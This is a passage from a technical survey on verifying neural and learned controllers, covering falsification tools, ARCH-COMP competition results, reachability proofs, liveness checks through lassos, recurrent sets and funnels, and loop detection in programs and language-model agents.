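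Combining margins measured on different scales can also mislead the search. Suppose a car must stay below a speed of 120 and an engine speed of 4,750 revolutions per minute. When the car's speed is 80 and the engine speed is 4,600, the margins are 40 and 150. The combined margin is the smaller one, 40, so the optimiser tries to raise the car's speed, even though the engine speed is only 3% below its limit. The falsification tool ForeSee avoids such comparisons by choosing which part of the requirement to try to violate.

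Another approach is to train a second agent to cause failures. *Adaptive stress testing* rewards this agent for causing a violation and for choosing likely disturbances, so it searches for plausible failures. The recent tool CRLFal also uses reinforcement learning, but its reward measures how much the latest part of a run contributed to violating the requirement.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares falsification tools in an annual competition. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. One task is to make a car with an automatic transmission exceed a speed of 120 within 20 seconds. Random sampling failed in all ten trials, while CRLFal succeeded in all ten, after 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, succeeded on its first simulation every time. Its prompts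 include the signals' real names, from which GPT-5 could probably infer that the car should accelerate hard without braking. This may be harder for a controller with less familiar inputs.

Most of the competition's systems don't have neural controllers, but one uses a neural controller to keep a magnet floating near a target position. For one version of its requirement, GLLMPro found a violation in all ten trials and random sampling did so in four, but a Bayesian optimiser from the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox found none. An auditor using only that optimiser might have concluded that the controller was safe. No tool reported a violation for another neural controller, which regulates the pressure in a steam condenser. That controller may meet its requirement, or the tools may have missed inputs that cause a violation.

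Statistical estimates can add some information when a search finds no violation, but they can be misleading. Part-X, for example, estimates a 95% confidence upper bound on the share of inputs that cause a violation. For one gear-shifting requirement, this bound was zero even though Part-X found violations in all ten trials.

### What current tools can prove

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) describes the latest competition for neural-network controllers in a closed loop. Four tools attempted 12 problems on the same hardware, mainly using reachability analysis. The table gives results for three of the tools on seven tasks. Some of these tasks require the system to reach a goal by a fixed time. This is a deadline property, and therefore a safety property.

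| Task | State variables | Controller decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | proof, 3 s | proof, 3 s | proof, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | proof, 33 s | proof, 58 min | no proof |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | violation, 7 s | violation, 6 s | violation, 2 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | proof, 412 s | proof, 135 s | no proof |
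| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 30 | proof, 2 s | proof, 22 s | proof, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no result | no proof |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | proof for a smaller starting set, 227 s | no proof | no result |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. Two tools proved the 12-variable quadrotor safe, but no tool succeeded on the full starting set of CartPole, which has four variables. CartPole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run contains 500 decisions, and the overestimate of the reachable states can grow at each one. CORA succeeded only when the starting range of every variable was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

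The spacecraft docking problem is still unsolved. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Simulations suggest that it does, but the sets CORA computes grow too large to prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also leaves very little room for error, since at the nearest starting point, about 99 metres away, the fastest permitted start is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach completed a proof with the range of starting speeds halved.

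How a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first safe and 2 seconds to prove the second safe.

These results are weak evidence about large policies. The competition's networks have at most about a thousand neurons, and the report describes only the docking and navigation controllers as trained with reinforcement learning. The results are essentially the same as in 2025, apart from some faster run times.

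A tool's verdict can depend on how it models the controller. Three of the four tools model the controller of a single pendulum as holding each action until its next decision, and all three proved that the controller meets its requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, models the action as changing continuously, and it found a violation in that model. An auditor comparing two tools should therefore check that they analysed the same closed loop.

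### Combining the searches

Falsification is usually worth trying first, because it takes little compute and a violation that someone can replay proves the controller unsafe. CORA, for example, simulates random runs before attempting a proof. If a run violates the requirement, CORA checks that run with reachability analysis, because simulations contain small numerical errors.

If simulation finds nothing, reachability analysis can show where to look next. For controller B, with the starting interval split into five pieces, it proves three pieces safe. In the other two, half of the starts lead to a collision, compared with a fifth of the starts in the whole interval. The verifier can search only those two pieces, using more simulations or bounded model checking.

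Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, tested this strategy on a water tank and a car engine. Their tool discards groups of runs that reachability analysis proves safe and ranks the rest by how likely they are to contain a violation. It found violations up to 98.27% faster. The controllers in these tests were ordinary programs, and a neural network modeled the physical system, so the speedup may differ for learned controllers.

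## Searching for loops in which the goal is never reached

The searches in the previous section all look for a reachable bad state. A lasso may contain no bad state, but it is still a violation because the system returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. An ordinary safety checker can't detect this return because it checks one state at a time and doesn't record the path.

### Turning a loop into a reachable state

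Biere and colleagues found a way to check liveness with a safety checker. They extend the model so that it can save a copy of its current state at any step, but only once per run. A flag records whether the run has reached the goal. The liveness requirement fails if and only if some run can return to its saved state with the flag still off. Checking for such a run is a safety problem, so any safety checker can do it.

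Suppose a robot starts in the hall and must eventually reach its charger. It goes from the hall to the corridor and from the corridor to the office. From the office, it goes either back to the corridor or on to the charger, where it stays. This run violates the requirement:

| Step | Location | Saved copy | Charger reached? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hall | empty | no | |
| 1 | corridor | empty | no | the model saves "corridor" |
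| 2 | office | corridor | no | |
| 3 | corridor | corridor | no | the location matches the copy |

The hall is the stem of the lasso, and the corridor and office form its loop. If the model had saved the hall instead, there would have been no match, because the robot never goes back there. The checker explores every possible choice of when to save, so nobody has to pick the right moment. If the robot goes to the charger and stays there, the charger can match its own saved copy, but the flag is on by then, so the checker reports nothing.

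Each fairness assumption needs one more flag, which records whether the run has satisfied the assumption since the state was saved. The checker then reports only loops in which all these flags are on.

The main drawback is that the copy doubles the number of state variables, which roughly squares the number of states. A system with N states can grow to 2N(N + 1), so the robot's four states become at most 40, and a million states become about two trillion. But the search doesn't get much deeper. If the original system takes at most d steps to get from any state to any other that it can reach, the extended one takes at most 4d + 3.

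Biere and colleagues tested the method on the protocol that devices on a FireWire cable use to elect a leader. Their check took 3.5 to 6 times as long as a dedicated liveness check on the correct protocol, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as long on a version with a bug, including the time to produce the counterexample. Although it is slower, the method finds the shortest possible lasso.

### Two alternatives for finite systems

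*A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts*, by Claessen and Sörensson, presents k-liveness, an algorithm that avoids the copy by counting. It takes a requirement of the form F G q, "eventually q holds for ever", and standard constructions can put any temporal-logic formula into that form. It then uses a safety check to try to prove that q fails at most k times in any run, starting with k = 0 and adding 1 after each failed attempt.

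Suppose someone can knock the balanced pendulum over once, at any time. The time after which it stays up for good has no bound, but if it always takes eight steps to swing back up, it is down for at most eight steps in total, so the proof succeeds at k = 8. In a finite system, some k always works if the requirement holds. If no k worked, q would fail more times in some run than there are states. Two of these failures would then occur in the same state, and the system could repeat the steps between them forever, violating the requirement.

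A failed attempt may only mean that k is too small, so it is not a counterexample. Claessen and Sörensson consider their algorithm impractical for finding violations, so they alternate it with bounded model checking. Their combined tool won the liveness track of the 2011 hardware model checking competition.

A newer algorithm, rlive, builds a counterexample piece by piece. Xia, Cimatti and colleagues (2024) introduced it for finite systems in *Avoiding the Shoals*. It finds a reachable state in which q fails, then searches from there for another such state, and repeats. If it reaches the same state twice, the path contains a loop. If the path can't continue, the failed search yields a set of states from which q can fail only finitely many more times. The algorithm blocks this set, called a shoal, and backtracks. Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *Certifying rlive*, use the shoals to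 generate proofs that a theorem prover can check. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues have extended rlive to systems with infinitely many states.

Researchers have tested these algorithms mainly on hardware, which has finitely many states. To use the finite versions on a neural policy, a verifier would first have to divide the state space into cells, and loops between cells are often spurious. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* describes an attempt to do this for a docking spacecraft. The researchers divided its positions and velocities into cells, drew an arrow wherever one step could lead from one cell to another, and looked for cycles. They kept finding longer cycles even as they split the cells further. Such a cycle doesn't show that the spacecraft can circle forever, because the next arrow may start from a different point in the cell than the one the spacecraft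 reached.

### Closing a loop in a neural policy

Searching the policy directly avoids cells. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, do this in the first version of whiRL. A bounded query already contains all k states as separate variables, so it needs no saved copy. The solver looks for states x₁ to xₖ that satisfy

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬Goal(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬Goal(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁)

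The last bracket closes the loop by making the final state equal to an earlier one.

The condition I(x₁), that the run begins at a permitted start, matters as much here as in a safety search. Without it, the solver could report that the cart stays at 0.8 forever, because controller A never moves a cart that stands there. But the cart never reaches 0.8 from a permitted start. With the condition, the query has no solution for any k because the cart's positions never repeat, even though controller A never docks the cart. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect violations of this kind.

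A clock or step counter in the state also prevents an exact return to an earlier state. For such systems, Eliyahu and colleagues drop the last bracket and look only for a long run of non-goal states, which they call "bounded liveness". This checks only whether the system reaches the goal by a deadline. If neither the policy nor the environment uses the counter, an auditor can do better by ignoring it when comparing states and keeping the last bracket.

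### A robot that turns on the spot

The clearest application to learned policies is in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022), which studies policies that steer the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot, to a target without a map. Each policy receives the distances measured by seven laser beams, spaced 30 degrees apart, and the direction and distance of the target. At each step, the robot either drives 5 centimetres forward or turns 30 degrees left or right on the spot.

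The researchers trained policies with three common algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept 260 from each, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training. Each policy network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They checked six properties for each of the 780 policies with the solver Marabou and allowed 12 hours per query.

Three of the properties are about collisions, and each involves a single decision. In each, an obstacle is at most 18.5 centimetres away, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, while all the other beams show enough room to turn. The policy violates the property if it drives forward.

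The other three properties are about loops:

- The robot alternates between turning right and turning left.
- It turns left twelve times, which brings it full circle.
- It turns right twelve times.

These loops are easy to encode because the angle between the beams equals the angle of one turn. If the readings before a right turn are (l₁, …, l₇), they are (l₂, …, l₈) afterwards, and only l₈ is new. Turning back left restores the original readings. The query for the alternating loop therefore needs two copies of the network and eight distances, and the solver looks for distances at which the first copy turns right and the second turns left. The full-circle queries need twelve copies but only twelve distances, because a robot that turns on the spot measures distances in only twelve directions.

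At the end of each loop, all nine inputs have their original values. The policy has no memory, so it must repeat the same turns forever if the turns are exact and nothing nearby moves. This meets the requirement that the whole state recur exactly.

Under the same conditions, the three loop properties cover every way of getting stuck in place. A robot that never drives forward either keeps turning the same way, and so turns through a full circle, or switches turning direction at some point. If it turns right and then left, it returns to the heading where it turned right before, so it turns right again and alternates forever.

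The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, for which Marabou found a violation.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead and to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead and to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circle to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
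| Full circle to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that satisfied all six were trained with PPO.

These figures are compatible with a 96% success rate because training measures how often a policy fails, while a query determines whether it fails in any situation, however rare. The queries treat almost any combination of laser readings as possible, since a robot without a map could meet any arrangement of obstacles. The researchers also ran policies on a physical robot and confirmed that those the solver had flagged did misbehave, so the violations are not just artefacts of the model.

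The full-circle results are less complete than the others. Of the 4,680 queries, 9.6% timed out, all of them 12-step queries. These timeouts made up 29% of all 12-step queries and about half of the 12-step queries for DDQN. Of the 12-step DDQN queries that finished, 44.8% found a loop. Depending on the results of those that timed out, the share with a loop could be anywhere from 22% to 73%.

Another limitation is that a policy can pass and still drive into an obstacle when "forward" wins narrowly, because the researchers counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a clear margin. For collisions, the margin was larger than three quarters of the gaps between the best and second-best actions in ordinary runs. For loops, they divided that margin by the number of steps. Requiring a margin made the three algorithms easier to compare, and a violation with a wide margin is probably less likely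 to disappear because of a little sensor noise. An auditor who wants a proof should set the margin to zero.

The two policies that passed also differ in how useful they are. One may drive forward when an obstacle is a little over 0.42 metres ahead, while the other never does so when the obstacle is closer than 0.88 metres. The more cautious policy could have trouble reaching a target near a wall.

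Policies sometimes lost a good property with more training. The researchers saved each policy at five stages of training and, for the full-circle properties, counted 21 such cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and 1 with PPO. A loop check on an earlier version of a policy is therefore weak evidence about the final version.

The study also compared the solver with a gradient attack, a much faster method that repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the controller closer to choosing the wrong action. The attack found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations, or 67%. The share was 88% for Reinforce and 53% for DDQN. Each attack began at the centre of the permitted inputs and took 40 steps, so trying more starting points might have found more violations. The researchers used the attack only for collisions because they considered it unsuitable for loops over several steps.

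### Loops that involve driving

The loop queries leave out every loop in which the robot moves forward. A robot that drives round a table forever would pass all of them. After a turn, six of the seven readings are known, but after a forward step, all seven depend on the shapes of the surrounding obstacles, which a model without a map doesn't contain. If the verifier leaves the new readings unconstrained, obstacles can appear and vanish between steps, and the solver will report loops that couldn't happen in a real room. Amir, Corsi and colleagues describe their loop properties as weaker than the real requirement that the robot eventually reaches its target.

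An auditor who knows where the robot will work could add the floor plan to the model. The robot's position and heading would then determine its readings, and the loop query above would apply. But that query requires the robot to return to exactly the same state, and a robot that has driven round a table may come back a millimetre from where it started.

Later research seems to have turned from finding such loops to proving that the system makes progress. For example, one method in Marzari and colleagues' comparison verifies learned Lyapunov functions. The spacecraft work described below, however, can allow movement because equations give the next position exactly.

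### Ruling out long runs without the goal

The second version of whiRL already contained a query for proving liveness. Instead of looking for a closed loop, Amir and colleagues look for any k successive non-goal states:

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬Goal(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬Goal(xₖ)

If no such sequence exists, every k successive states include a goal state, so the system can't avoid the goal forever. This is stronger than liveness because it also guarantees that, from any point in any run, the system reaches a goal state within the next k states.

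If the solver does find a sequence, it has not found a liveness violation. The run hasn't returned to an earlier state, and it might reach the goal at the next step. It may also begin in a state that the system never reaches, since the query doesn't require a permitted start. Even with that requirement added, the cart shows how little a solution means:

| Controller | Does a run of k non-goal states exist? | What the cart really does |
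|---|---|---|
| C | yes up to k = 5, no from k = 6 | always docks, within five steps |
| A | yes for every k | never docks |
| D | yes for every k | always docks, but with no common deadline |

For controller C, the query proves docking at k = 6. It doesn't distinguish controller A from controller D, although one never docks and the other always does. A finite system doesn't have this problem, because a long enough run of non-goal states must contain a loop. With real-valued states, a solution to the query only refutes the claim that the controller docks by a given deadline. The next step is to look for a closed loop or some other proof that the run never reaches the goal.

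Amir and colleagues applied the query to the congestion controller Aurora, whose initial set contains every state, so it made no difference that the query can start anywhere. They proved two liveness properties:

- If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. The proof succeeded at k = 2.
- If conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. This proof needed k = 5.

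The first version of whiRL had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions, which violates a safety requirement. The liveness proof limits how often this can happen, because it shows that Aurora raises its rate in at least one of any two successive decisions in the conditions the proof covers.

The scope of the second result depends on the definition of "poor". Amir and colleagues define it to mean that Aurora has been sending data at least twice as fast as it arrives, while the delay has stayed steady and close to its minimum. This describes a network with small buffers, which drops excess data instead of holding it. The proof doesn't cover congestion in a network with large buffers, where it first appears as a growing delay.

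### From long runs to steady progress

A spacecraft that starts far from its target may need hundreds of steps to arrive, and no solver can handle hundreds of copies of the network. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* therefore uses k-induction to prove that the spacecraft makes some progress every few steps. The natural measure of progress is the distance to the target, calculated as |x| + |y| because solvers handle this more easily than the true distance. But a spacecraft that is drifting away has to slow down before it can come back, so its distance doesn't always fall. The paper therefore checks the weaker property that after k steps, either the distance or the speed has fallen by more than a fixed amount ε.

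If this holds in every state, the spacecraft must at some point move towards the target. Otherwise the distance would never fall, so the speed would have to keep falling by more than ε until it became negative, which is impossible.

Along each axis, the researchers checked positions up to 25 metres from the target and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. They ended up with 71 regions, and the proof succeeded in all of them. The required k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half of the regions took less than two seconds, but the slowest took 72 minutes. The regions close to the target were the hardest.

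The proof covers a controller that the researchers had redesigned to make it easier to verify. The original had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and for many regions the solver returned a counterexample for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft starts less than a metre from the target, moves steadily away, and turns back only after many steps. That run violates the progress property for each k tested, but it doesn't show that the spacecraft never docks. In the redesign, the researchers cut the layers to 20 neurons, removed the speed information from the inputs, and rewarded the controller for reducing |x| + |y|. They also started training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150. An auditor who receives a frozen policy can't make any of these changes.

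The researchers point out that even for the new controller, the property doesn't prove that the spacecraft arrives. A planet on an elongated orbit, for example, gets closer to its star on the way in and slows down on the way out, so either its distance or its speed is always about to fall, yet it repeats the same orbit and never arrives. The researchers also proved the property only for the region they checked, so a proof of arrival would have to show that the spacecraft stays inside that region.

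To rule out such orbits, the researchers propose a second property: once the spacecraft starts moving towards the target, it must get closer by at least ε within some number of steps. They left its proof to future work. They had more success with a certificate, a single function whose value must fall at every step until the spacecraft reaches the target.

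## Showing lack of progress when no state repeats

A lasso proves that a controller can run for ever without reaching its goal, but some controllers fail in this way without ever returning to an earlier state. Under controller A, a cart that starts at 2 is at

xₜ = 1 + 2⁻ᵗ

after t steps, so it never repeats a position and never docks. A search for loops finds nothing here, but it also finds nothing for controller C, which docks from every start. A failed search for loops is therefore no evidence that a controller makes progress.

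A run can also avoid repeating a state without converging to a point. Suppose a robot turns on the spot by one radian, about 57 degrees, at every step. A full circle is 2π radians and π is irrational, so the robot never faces exactly the same direction twice. After 44 turns it is only about one degree from its original heading, but a near repeat doesn't prove that the robot is stuck. For example, under controller D, a cart that starts very close to 1 barely moves for several steps before it docks.

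### A set that the cart never leaves

A *closed recurrent set* can take the place of a lasso as evidence. It is a set G of states that meets four conditions:

1. The system can reach G from a permitted start.
2. G contains no goal state.
3. Every state in G has a next state.
4. Every next state of a state in G is also in G.

Once the system enters G, it can always continue but can never leave, so it never reaches the goal. For controller A, the positions 1 < x ≤ 2 form such a set. The cart starts there, and the dock lies outside. From any x in the set, the cart moves to (x + 1)/2, which is above 1 and at most 1.5. An engineer learns more from this set than from a single lasso, because it proves that the cart never docks from any permitted start.

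If the system is deterministic, the states in a lasso's loop also form a closed recurrent set. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine, 2025) therefore treats a repeated state as the trivial case of a proof that a program never stops.

Disturbances make the fourth condition harder to meet, because the system must then stay in G whatever the environment does. Under controller C, the cart stays at 2 forever only if every command gets lost. The set containing only position 2 is *recurrent*, since each state in it has at least one next state in the set, but it isn't closed. Ben-Amram and colleagues cite a proof that any system with a recurrent set has a closed one under some restriction of its choices. Here the restriction is that every command gets lost. An auditor should ask for the restriction along with the set, because the restriction describes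 what the environment must do to keep the cart from docking, and a fairness assumption may rule that out.

For ordinary programs, a tool can start from a template such as a ≤ x ≤ b and have a solver look for values of a and b that satisfy the conditions. For controller A, a = 1 and b = 2 work. For simple loops over the real numbers with linear updates, this search always finds a recurrent set if one fits the template. Nobody knows whether every endless loop with linear constraints has a recurrent set that finitely many linear inequalities can describe.

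For a neural policy, reachability tools could do the same job, although this is an inference, not established practice. The auditor treats the dock as the forbidden region and looks for a proof that the cart never enters it. Under controller A, the exact set of reachable positions goes from (1, 2] to (1, 1.5] in one step. The second set lies inside the first and neither overlaps the dock, so that step completes the proof.

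### Funnels, for goals that come and go

A closed recurrent set is enough to show failure when the controller only has to reach its goal once. A stronger requirement is that a robot must eventually stay in its charger forever (F G charging). A run that violates this requirement may still visit the charger many times, so the evidence must show that the robot is outside the charger infinitely often.

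Consider a hand-made robot whose trips get longer and longer. On trip n it is away for n steps, then spends one step in the charger and leaves again. Its state is (n, r), where r is the number of steps until it is back in the charger:

(1, 1), (1, 0), (2, 2), (2, 1), (2, 0), (3, 3), …

No state repeats, because n keeps growing. The states with n ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ r ≤ n form a set that the robot never leaves, but this doesn't prove a violation. A robot that stayed in the charger after its first trip would never leave that set either.

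*LTL falsification in infinite-state systems* (Cimatti, Griggio and Magnago, 2022) adds the missing part of the argument with a structure called a *funnel*. A funnel has a source region, a destination region, a rule for moving, and a ranking function that counts down to 0. In the robot's funnel, the source region is the set just described, the destination region contains the states at the start of a trip (r = n), and the rank is r.

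| Condition on a funnel | Why the robot meets it |
|---|---|
| Every state in the source region has a next state | The robot either continues its trip or starts another |
| While the rank is above 0, each step stays in the source region | During a trip, r falls by 1 and n stays the same |
| While the rank is above 0, each step lowers it | r falls by 1 |
| When the rank is 0, the next step leads into the destination region | The robot leaves the charger on trip n + 1 |

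A *funnel-loop* is a chain of funnels in which each destination region lies inside the next funnel's source region, and the last lies inside the first funnel's source region. The robot needs only one funnel, because the start of a trip is already in the source region. Whenever the rank reaches 0, the robot leaves the charger and a new countdown begins. Each countdown must end, but the countdowns can get longer without limit.

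A funnel-loop is a counterexample if it also meets three conditions: the system can reach it, the system can make every move in it, and its last destination region contains only states that count against the requirement. Here those are states in which the robot is away from its charger.

Cimatti and colleagues prove that every violation has a funnel-loop with a single funnel, though not necessarily one that a finite formula can describe. The problem is undecidable, so no tool can find every violation. Their tool, F3, found violations in 333 of 455 test problems, with a limit of one hour per problem. nuXmv, the only other tool that could handle every type of problem, found violations in 144 with its bounded model checker.

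F3 found the violation in all 82 non-terminating programs, but in only 4 of the 9 models that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, which are the test cases most like a controller. It solved four more of these models when given handwritten descriptions of how some of the variables behave.

The one problem F3 never solved was a ball that bounces for ever at shorter and shorter intervals, in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. F3 uses linear ranking functions, which need a minimum amount of progress at every step, and this ball has no such minimum. A person can still describe such a run. In *Proving the existence of fair paths in infinite-state systems*, Cimatti, Griggio and Magnago cover every bounce of a similar ball with two regions, one for the ball leaving the ground and one for it landing. The speed in both regions is inversely proportional to the number of bounces so far.

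### Loops between cells

A search for such evidence often starts with a loop between cells of the state space. The cell 1 < x ≤ 1.5 has an arrow back to itself under three of the cart's controllers, for a different reason in each case.

| Controller | What happens in the cell | What the loop means |
|---|---|---|
| C | Every position leaves within two steps | Spurious: no run follows it twice |
| D | Every position leaves, but some take a million steps | Spurious: runs can follow it any number of times, but not for ever |
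| A | No position ever leaves | Genuine, although no position repeats |

For controller C, a solver can expose the false alarm by showing that no run stays in the cell for two steps. Counterexample-guided refinement can then cut the cell at 1.3. Every position above the cut moves below it, and every position at or below the cut leaves the original cell, so the loop disappears.

Cutting doesn't work for controller D, which doubles the cart's distance from 1 at each step. A cart at 1 + 1/2ᵐ stays in the cell for m − 1 more steps, and m can be as large as we like. The piece next to 1 still has an arrow to itself however finely a verifier cuts the cell. The proof needs a reason why the loop must end. Here, the distance keeps doubling but can't exceed 0.5 inside the cell. Verifiers express such a reason as a *well-founded relation*, a relation between an earlier and a later state that no endless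 chain of states can satisfy.

Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, in *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive*, automate both remedies in an algorithm called rlive-inf. One of their examples is a program with four stages and two whole numbers, x and y. The program can repeat stage 2 only while x is above 0, and each repeat lowers x. It can repeat stage 3 only while y is below 2, and each repeat raises y. The requirement is that the program eventually stays in stage 4. The algorithm proves it as follows:

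1. At first, the cells record only the stage, and rlive-inf finds a loop from stage 2 to itself.
2. The program can repeat stage 2 any number of times if x starts high enough, so no limit on the number of repeats rules the loop out. The algorithm adds the relation "x has fallen and is still at least 1". It also splits the cells according to whether x is at least 1.
3. It then finds a loop from stage 3 to itself, and adds the relation "y has risen and is at most 1", with a matching split.
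4. No suspicious loop remains, so the requirement holds.

After adding a relation, rlive-inf considers only loops that contain an earlier and a later state that no known relation connects. This can't make it miss a real violation, because every infinite violating run contains such a pair, whatever finite collection of well-founded relations the algorithm has added.

Given 20 minutes per problem, rlive-inf solved 613 of 835 problems, and the best earlier method solved 591. On the problems that both solved, rlive-inf was 6.47 times as fast on average. It found violations in 133 of the 613 problems it solved.

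All of those violations were lassos, because rlive-inf reports a violation only when it finds a lasso. It would never finish on controller A, because the loop next to 1 is genuine, so no correct relation can rule it out, and there is no lasso to report. The researchers acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a method that finds violations without lassos. Controller A's set, 1 < x ≤ 2, fits the linear templates that F3 uses. Controller D's first steps can be arbitrarily small, so it would be difficult for any tool limited to linear ranking functions.

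Tools for small programs already work well. In *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis*, Rosarius and colleagues (2026) checked four requirements on each of 318 C programs. Their tool, MoAT, settled 1,222 of the 1,272 cases, finding violations in 931, and took about a second per case. To refute a requirement, it looks for a cycle that the program can reach and then follow forever. But MoAT works on programs with whole-number variables, and F3 and rlive-inf were tested on programs, protocols and simple physical models, so these results don't show how well the methods would work on a neural policy.

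### Computers have finitely many states

An engineer might object that every endless run must eventually repeat a state, because real controllers run on computers, which have finitely many states. This is correct for a simulation of controller A. Double precision, a standard format for storing numbers, represents values just above 1 only at intervals of 2⁻⁵². After 52 steps from 2, the cart is at 1 + 2⁻⁵², the smallest value above 1 that the format can hold. The next position should be 1 + 2⁻⁵³, but this is exactly halfway between two representable values, and the usual rounding rule takes it to 1. The cart stays there from step 53 on, because the displacement at 1 is zero. The simulated run is therefore a lasso, with a stem of 53 positions and a loop of one.

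A lasso in the computer's arithmetic doesn't show what happens in the real-valued model. If the goal were x ≤ 1, the simulated cart would reach it at step 53, but the real-valued cart never would. If the computer always rounded upwards, the simulated cart would stay at 1 + 2⁻⁵² and also never reach the goal. In single precision, a shorter format that neural networks often use, the simulated cart would reach 1 at step 24.

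For the original dock, an auditor can avoid the problem by using a slightly larger set. The computer's rounding moves the cart to exactly 1, which is outside the set 1 < x ≤ 2. The set 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 is closed in both kinds of arithmetic, so the cart never docks in either version.

Restricting a variable to whole numbers can also change whether a loop ends. Ben-Amram and colleagues give a loop that multiplies x by 3/2 for as long as x is at least 2. With fractions it runs for ever, but with whole numbers it must stop, because x eventually becomes odd. Starting from 4, x becomes 6 and then 9, and multiplying 9 by 3/2 does not give a whole number. Limited storage can also create an endless loop. A loop that subtracts 1 from x as long as x is at least 0 ends in ordinary arithmetic. But if the computer stores x as an unsigned 16-bit number, subtracting 1 from 0 gives 65,535, so the loop never ends.

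The objection is also weaker for a physical cart than for a simulated one, because the computer rounds the sensor reading but not the cart's actual position. The same reading can therefore recur when the cart is in a slightly different position.

Even when a repeat is certain, it may come too late to be useful. If a system has N states and its transitions behave like a random map, the expected wait for the first repeat is about √(πN/2) steps. Two 32-bit variables have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, so the expected wait is about 5.4 billion steps, or 17 years at ten decisions a second. Each further 32-bit variable multiplies the wait by 65,536. Real controllers are not random maps, so the wait can be far shorter or longer. Controller A repeats after 53 steps, but a 64-bit clock runs through all 2⁶⁴ of its values before repeating.

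In practice, many faulty programs do repeat a state soon enough for the repeat to be detected. *EndWatch* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) checks for repeats while a program runs. When a loop is too complex to analyse in advance, it saves a fingerprint of the state every 100 passes, and less often in very long runs. It reports an endless loop when the current state matches a saved one.

EndWatch tries to record only the variables that affect when the loop ends, because recording an irrelevant variable can hide a real repeat and omitting a relevant one can cause a false alarm. It detected 208 of 238 non-terminating programs, while the best competing tool detected 160. Developers can choose to run EndWatch only on tests that exceeded a time limit. An auditor with a list of timed-out episodes could do the same, provided the simulator is deterministic and exposes its whole state.

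### Memory and continued learning

The numbers that a recurrent policy carries from one step to the next are part of the state, and they can keep changing while the robot appears to do nothing. Suppose a cart stands at 0.8, outside the dock, and its policy updates one hidden number by the rule

h′ = 0.9h + 0.1

starting from h = 0. The policy drives on once h exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the cart waits until h has changed 29 times and then moves. With a threshold of 1, it never moves, because h gets closer and closer to 1 without exceeding it. A log of positions looks the same in both cases until the cart with the lower threshold drives off.

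The complete state doesn't repeat during the wait under either policy, so a search for lassos can't distinguish them. A closed recurrent set can distinguish them, and for the threshold of 1 it consists of the states with x = 0.8 and 0 ≤ h ≤ 1. A real recurrent network may have hundreds of hidden values, which would make such a set much harder to find.

If the policy keeps learning after deployment, its weights change and it is no longer a fixed function. The definitions still work if the state includes the weights and the transition relation includes the learning rule. Suppose a robot at a junction values "left" at 1 and "right" at 0.5, always takes the direction with the higher value, and lowers the value of "left" by 10% after each failure. After going left and failing seven times, it values "left" at 0.48 and goes right. With frozen weights, it would have gone left forever. An auditor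 who checks only the frozen policy would report a loop that the deployed robot escapes. Similarly, a proof that the frozen policy makes progress may no longer hold after the next update.

### Agents that repeat themselves

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search or a command, and reads the result. The model's input, called its context, usually contains a record of earlier steps. As long as the agent keeps its full history, the context grows at every step, so the complete state can't repeat even if the agent does the same thing each time.

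Studies of agents therefore often use "loop" to mean something weaker than a lasso. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as looping if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. On a benchmark of tasks that require many tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it kept its full history, and in 57.3% when it summarised its history whenever that history exceeded 4,096 tokens (pieces of words).

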